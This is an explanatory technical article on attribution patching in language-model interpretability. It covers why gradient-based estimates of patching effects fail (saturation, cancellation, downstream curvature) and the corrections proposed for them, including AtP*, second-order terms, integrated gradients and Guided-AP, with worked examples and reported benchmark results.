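Nanda recommends using the method to search for candidates, then testing the best ones with exact patching. Wrongly scoring a component near zero is worse than wrongly scoring it high, because a high score leads to one wasted measurement at most, while a component scored near zero will never be measured. He found that the estimates were decent for small activations, such as the outputs of single heads, but bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

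### When the slope is nearly zero

A head that attends to two tokens gives the first an attention weight of σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function and z is the first token's matching score minus the second's. If a patch moves z from 5 to −5, the weight falls from 0.993 to 0.007, a change of −0.987, and the head switches almost completely from the first token to the second.

The slope of the sigmoid at z = 5 is only 0.0066. Multiplying it by the change of −10 gives an estimate of −0.066, about a fifteenth of the true effect. The sigmoid is saturated (nearly flat) at z = 5, and its steep part lies in the middle of the path. Expanding at −5 instead doesn't help, because the sigmoid is equally flat there.

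The second derivative at 5 is −0.00656, so the second-order term is ½ · (−0.00656) · 10² = −0.328. Adding it to the first-order estimate gives −0.394, which is six times that estimate but only 40 per cent of the true change.

A poor choice of output measure can make the first-order term zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out this problem with the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. The divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so the unpatched model is at a minimum and every first derivative is zero. The first-order term vanished for the same reason in Optimal Brain Damage.

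### How accurate are the estimates in practice?

Syed and colleagues used attribution patching to score a network's edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They kept the highest-scoring edges as the circuit and compared it with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand for three tasks. The competing method, ACDC, removes edges one at a time, using exact patching to decide which ones matter. Attribution patching recovered the known circuits better on two of the three tasks, with far less computation.

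Attribution patching agreed poorly with exact patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, with an R² of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are, but scatter alone could produce this slope. The slope of a least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the correlation here is √0.27 = 0.52, so the two sets of scores have almost the same spread. A few outlying edges provide better evidence of overestimation. When the researchers gradually moved the activations of these edges from their clean to their corrupted values, the change in output levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

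Poor estimates can still recover a circuit well, because they only have to rank the edges well enough to put each one on the correct side of the cut-off. Human-made circuits are also imperfect, as Syed and colleagues acknowledge, so a method can agree with them without being accurate. Running ACDC on the edges that attribution patching had kept gave better results than attribution patching alone.

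Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two main reasons why attribution patching can make important components look unimportant. One is saturation in the attention softmax, as in the sigmoid example. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effects through later layers. For example, if a component raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.6 through a later layer, but the linear estimate of the second effect is −0.95, the estimated total effect is 0.05 instead of 0.4.

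Kramár and colleagues' revised method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights after a patch to the queries or keys instead of linearising the softmax. To deal with cancellation, it repeats the backward pass, removing the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the results. They report that ordinary attribution patching beat the other fast methods they tried and that AtP* improved on it significantly. They also give a way to bound the probability that an important component remains undetected.

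Layer normalisation was another possible source of error. Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity", and removing it from GPT-2 made the direct effects of heads on the logits exactly linear, as described earlier. Baroni and colleagues tested whether removing it also improved attribution patching, using 480 indirect-object prompts and patching the residual stream before each block of GPT-2 Small. They found no improvement, with an average change per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082), where positive values would indicate improvement. The errors must come mainly from other nonlinear parts, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, at least for patches this large.

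Accuracy also varies between models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two robot-control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text, and compared estimated with measured effects for selected layers. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7, but 0.089 and not statistically significant for π0.5.

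Some of attribution patching's worst errors in π0.5 were on instructions with swapped directions. In four layers, it estimated effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between about −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251. The two models process language differently, through shared attention in π0.5 and separate cross-attention layers in GR00T, but this may not be the cause because they also differ in many other ways. Without checking the estimates on a new model, a researcher can't assume that they even rank its layers correctly.

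### Averaging or replacing the gradient

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the slope along the path. For the sigmoid, using ten evenly spaced points between 5 and −5 gives an estimated change in output of −0.987, correct to three decimal places. The drawback is that each component needs its own path and ten backward passes, because the other components in its layer and earlier layers must stay unchanged while the effect of patching it is estimated.

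A variant that needs less compute moves all the components together and computes every score from the same ten passes. But its scores don't measure the effect of patching one component alone. If the output is the product ab, patching only a from 2 to 3 changes the output by 2 when b is 2. Moving both activations from (2, 2) to (3, 5) gives a its earlier score of 3.5, which includes half of the interaction.

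Jafari, Eberle and colleagues proposed relevance patching in *RelP* (2025). It keeps the difference a′ − a but replaces the gradient with the coefficients of layer-wise relevance propagation, so it needs no additional passes. Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that improve the faithfulness of circuit discovery in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026).

The relevance rule's coefficients are not always closer to the true effect than the slope is. For GELU at z = 1, the slope is 1.08, while the relevance rule uses the ratio of output to input, which is 0.84. The table shows the effect of patching z to two different values.

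| Patch | True change | Using the gradient | Using the relevance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| z from 1 to 0 | −0.84 | −1.08 | −0.84 |
| z from 1 to 3 | 2.15 | 2.17 | 1.68 |

The ratio, like the frozen version of Swish, is exact when the patch sets the value to zero. Activation patching usually copies in some other value, for which the tangent may be more accurate.

### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term for each component:

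corrected effect = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where δ = a′ − a.

H is the Hessian of the output measure with respect to the component's activation. The program can compute the term without computing all of H. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with δ, and differentiates the result in another backward pass to get the vector Hδ. It then takes the dot product of Hδ with δ.

The same quantity gives a warning when the first-order estimate is unreliable. The reliability score is the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate:

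reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 · |∇M(a) · δ|).

Despite the score's name, a high value means low reliability. In the sigmoid example the score is 0.328/0.066, or 4.9, which indicates a serious problem. The actual error is larger still, at 13.8 times the estimate, because the score omits terms beyond the second order.

When one step is too long, the multi-step version divides the path into K equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each. If the Hessian changes smoothly, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/K². For the sigmoid, five steps starting at z = 5, 3, 1, −1 and −3 give a total of −0.994, within 1 per cent of the true change.

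Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of models and tasks. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, recalling facts, and Greater-Than, which requires the model to predict a number larger than a given number in the prompt. The table shows the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
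|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, indirect objects | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Greater-Than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
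| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The correction worked well on indirect objects in most models but hardly at all on facts. On Pythia-410M, the activations changed so much that a single second-order step more than doubled the error. The paper states that one step reduces the error on attention heads by 72–90 per cent, but only one of the 14 combinations of model and task, Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, improved that much.

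The errors on factual recall probably have another source. With enough points, integrated gradients must converge to the exact effect of a patch, because it adds up the function's slopes along the path. But on Gemma-2-2B it left almost the same error as the five-step correction. Two different approximations of the same integral would rarely agree so closely unless both were near its true value. The remaining error may arise because the exact patches and the gradient calculations changed slightly different activations.

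### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the network downstream of the patched component rather than from the component itself. For a neuron with input z, activation function f and output h = f(z), let G(h) be everything the later layers do. The curvature of the final output with respect to z is

G″(h) · f′(z)² + G′(h) · f″(z).

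The left-hand term comes from the later layers and the right-hand term from the neuron's activation function. For example, if f(z) = z² and G(h) = h², the terms at z = 1 are 8 and 4, so a correction that included only the activation function's curvature would miss two thirds of the total.

In three model families, the full curvature was between 2 and 66 times the neuron's own f″(z), and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ² produced errors of over 750 per cent, worse than making no correction. These results are a good reason to compute the Hessian through the whole network, although the local correction tested here leaves out G′(h), the factor that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the final output. Backpropagation already computes this factor, so a fairer local correction would include it and might do much better.

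Another of their results suggests that the neuron's own curvature does matter. The one-step correction reduced the error by 56–67 per cent for patches to the input of a neuron's activation function, but by only 2–7 per cent for patches to its output. A patch to the output bypasses the activation function, so only downstream curvature contributes to the error. The conclusion is safer for attention heads, because a head's output passes through no further nonlinearity of its own before reaching later layers.

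### Is the correction worth its cost?

Plain attribution patching uses one backward pass for all components. The second-order term needs two backward passes per component, or 2K in the multi-step version. Exact patching needs only one forward pass per component, which takes about half as long as a backward pass. Measuring a component's effect exactly is therefore faster than estimating it with the second-order term.

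Zhang and Wang compare their method mainly with other estimates. They put the compute needed for integrated gradients on a model with 8 billion parameters at about 25 GPU-days per task, and for their one-step correction at 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. But finding the five heads with the largest true effects required exact patches on these models too.

They propose screening all components with attribution patching, computing their reliability scores and correcting only those that score above a threshold. On GPT-2, this achieved 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. However, the reliability score contains the second-order term, so computing it for a component also gives the one-step correction. The procedure therefore saves computation only if the score can be obtained with less computation, for example from a few earlier prompts, or if the correction takes several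 steps.

The score is a useful but imprecise warning. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and only 36 per cent of those flagged were that inaccurate. In GPT-2, the score correctly flagged a head that helps to detect repeated names. This head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved the head up to 12th, and a single exact patch would have given its true effect.

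### Learning from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which uses exact patches of some components to correct the estimates for the rest. The method relies on the observation that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign.

The method first selects a pilot sample that includes components with small, medium and large estimated effects. It measures their true effects and adds the median error (true effect minus estimate) to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the rest of the budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. Suppose the errors in the pilot sample are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.50. The median is 0.02, a sensible correction for a typical component. The outlier raises the mean to 0.116, which would be too large a correction for most components.

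On the neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 measurements per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17–26 per cent compared with spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, it reduced the error by 14–18 per cent while measuring about 1 per cent of the neurons. At the settings tested on Gemma-2-9B, it also had lower errors than the second-order corrections and integrated gradients.

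The pilot sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead raised the average error in eight of nine settings. The gains from the correction come mostly from components with small effects. Both Guided-AP and the simpler strategy found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction adds little for someone who wants only those neurons.

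A component's error can also recur from one prompt to the next. When an analysis covers many prompts, Guided-AP measures the errors on some of them and uses the results to correct each component's average effect. On factual recall, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79 per cent, but the method saves computation overall only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. On indirect-object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues consider this consistent with selection bias, because their calibration measured components only on prompts where the estimated effects were large.

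### What exact patching leaves open

Even a perfect measurement depends on how the two prompts differ. Both prompts in Nanda's example mention John and Mary in the same order and require a name as the answer. Patching therefore can't reveal how the model recognises that a name should come next, because that computation is the same in both runs. A corrupted prompt that reversed the first two names would reveal components that track their order, and one made of random words would involve many more components.

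The measured effect of a patch also depends on the output measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends the difference between two logits, because the effects of most patches add up on that scale. Suppose there are two possible answers, and three patches each raise the logit difference by 4, taking it from −8 to −4, 0 and then 4. The probability of the correct answer goes from 0.0003 to 0.018, 0.5 and 0.98. Measured in probabilities, the first patch appears to do almost nothing, although all three contributed equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) systematically examined output measures and methods of corrupting prompts, because researchers had reached little consensus on either.

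Patching only part of an activation can create an effect that neither original run contains. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this can happen when patching along one direction in a component's activation space. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (c, d), and the rest of the network ignores c and outputs d. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B, so the component contributes nothing to the difference between the outputs on the two prompts.

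We now copy only the part of the activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from prompt A to prompt B. The two activations differ by √2 in this direction, so the patch adds (1, 1) to (−1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output rises from 0 to 1. The diagonal direction differs between the prompts because of c and affects the output because of d, but in normal operation no information passes from c to d. Attribution patching gives the same effect of 1 because this network is linear, so the problem comes from the intervention rather than the approximation.

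Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small by training one to have the desired effect. The direction was in an MLP layer and appeared to encode the positions of names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that held up in further tests of how the model used it, so they don't regard all such patches as misleading.

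Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?* that other researchers dispute the dormant-pathway explanation, and propose a more general check that compares the effect of patching along the learned direction with the effect of patching the whole activation. To first order, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, changes the output by −1, and the two effects sum to 0, the effect of copying the entire activation. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

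Such excesses are common. On the CausalGym benchmark, directions found by the same kind of search scored a median of two to three times as high as patches of the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, rather than to have as large an effect as possible. A larger effect alone is therefore not better evidence that the network uses a learned direction.
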